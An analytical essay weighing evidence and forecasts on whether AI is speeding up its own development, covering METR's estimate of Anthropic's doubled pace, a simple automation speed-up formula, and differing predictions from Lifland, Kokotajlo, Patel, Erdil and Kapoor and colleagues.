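AP (2026) reported that Anthropic is developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year ago, but the estimate covers only well-specified tasks. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index have grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowers the figure to 1.4. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not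 cause the present acceleration, and guesses that AI's help with research accounts for perhaps 80% of it. METR adds that much of the evidence Anthropic removed from the published version had several plausible interpretations.

METR also thinks that factors other than AI probably influenced the acceleration of late 2025, so there is little reason to attribute that winter's jump in programming agents to AI improving itself. If AI has begun to speed up its own development, it did so later and without full automation. AI still can't make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though Anthropic's researchers spoke of "signs of life". *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the pace from rising further over the next year.

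Is automated AI research itself a threshold? There is a simple argument that it is. If AI does a share s of the work instantly and people do the rest at their old speed, research goes faster by a factor of

1 / (1 − s)

Automating half the work doubles the speed. Automating 80% multiplies it by 5, automating 95% multiplies it by 20, and the factor grows without limit as the share approaches 100%. AI that improves smoothly could therefore produce a sudden change when it takes over the last few tasks. However, this calculation leaves out computing power. Researchers have to run experiments, and an experiment that needs ten thousand chips for a week takes a week whether a person or an AI designed it.

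Lifland and colleagues treat full automation as the milestone that matters. They say a "superhuman AI researcher" exists once a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than have the best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, gave even odds of reaching it before 2029. Everyone who wrote the November update thought it would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down a lot. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually everything before 2028.

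The group got July or September 2027 by extending the recent improvement in AI's "research taste", its judgement about which experiments to run. It got late 2027 from the trend in the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation, and mid-2028 from the trend in workers' own estimates of their speed-up. Its full model, restricted to cases that match METR's estimate, gives February 2027. Several of these methods use METR's report as an input, so the agreement between the dates is less reassuring than it looks. The report's 80% is a guess, and the 1.7-fold speed-up that the group attributes to AI has little support without it.

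It is also worth asking how far one surprising report should have moved them. Suppose a forecaster really believed that a speed-up this large had a 4% chance. Suppose too that METR would report one 80% of the time if it were real, and 15% of the time if it weren't. The probability after reading the report is then

(0.04 × 0.80) / (0.04 × 0.80 + 0.96 × 0.15) ≈ 18%

Lifland and colleagues went much further and concluded that their model had been wrong. This is defensible if they never put much trust in its 4% figure, and they call their explanations of the error preliminary. But a reader who found the old model convincing has less reason to accept the new dates.

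Dwarkesh Patel changed his mind at about the same time for a different reason, AI's progress in mathematics. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), he writes that earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. In 2023 models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers, and this autumn one solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours.

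Patel argues that AI research has a lower threshold than most intellectual work. He concedes Toby Ord's point that models can prove things but show little sign of asking deep questions or founding new fields. That is a serious limitation in mathematics, where the goal is understanding. But an AI company mostly wants to know whether a change makes training cheaper or the model better, and it can find out by trying. Persistence and a wide knowledge of other people's ideas may be enough for that. Patel says his friend Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, thinks someone could have invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, two years earlier from ideas already in circulation.

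*Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) says it is "totally wrong" to look at a system like GPT-6 and suppose that it can automate all white-collar work. Patel has long argued that models lack basic abilities to learn on the job. He therefore expects AI to cross the threshold for AI research first, and the resulting progress to help it cross the others. His argument is weakest where it assumes that AI research is easy to check. A change that helps a small model may do nothing for a large one, and finding out takes a very expensive training run.

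Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind doubts that progress would go that far. In a discussion with Kokotajlo, *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), he puts the chance of a "software-only singularity" in the next three years at 10% to 20%, while Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. In this scenario, AI finds ways to get more out of a fixed stock of chips and data, and the improved AI finds more, repeating until the gains reach many powers of ten. Erdil's median forecast for full automation is 2040.

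A small calculation shows why this one disagreement can shift the date so much. Suppose the first doubling of software efficiency takes six months, and each later one takes f times as long as the one before. If f is below 1, better AI more than makes up for ideas becoming harder to find. Ten doublings, a thousandfold improvement, then take

| f | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|
| 0.8 | 2 years 3 months |
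| 1 | 5 years |
| 1.25 | almost 17 years |

Here the threshold is a property of research, and a small difference in f can determine whether progress explodes or fizzles out. METR's evidence comes from a single year at a single company and can't determine f. A doubled pace is consistent with both the start of an explosion and a single large boost to research from AI. Erdil is sceptical about the loop, but for 2027 he still expects AI that can beat any video game on the Steam store and robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed.

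Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect human and organisational change to set the pace of AI's effects on society, more than progress in capability. They still regard advanced AI as transformative, and they count AI that improves itself among the prospects that need evidence. On this view, usefulness depends on the organisation as well as the model. A hospital or a bank may need new rules, training and lines of responsibility before a model is worth using at all, and a better model doesn't supply them. AI would cross such thresholds one organisation at a time, over many years.

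This is compatible with most of what the others believe about AI companies. An AI laboratory has few customers to reassure when it automates its own research, and its staff can reorganise their work within weeks. But Kokotajlo and Patel expect AI to become good enough afterwards to get round the obstacles, while Kapoor and colleagues expect most of them to remain.

The coming year should narrow some of these differences. If the loop is strong, a repeat of METR's study in late 2027 should find a pace well above double, again without faster growth in compute. If the pace stays near double, or falls back once the first gains run out, Erdil's position will look more plausible. Neither result would be much evidence about hospitals and banks. To learn about those, researchers will have to time people doing the work before and after each new model, which hardly anyone did in the autumn of 2025.
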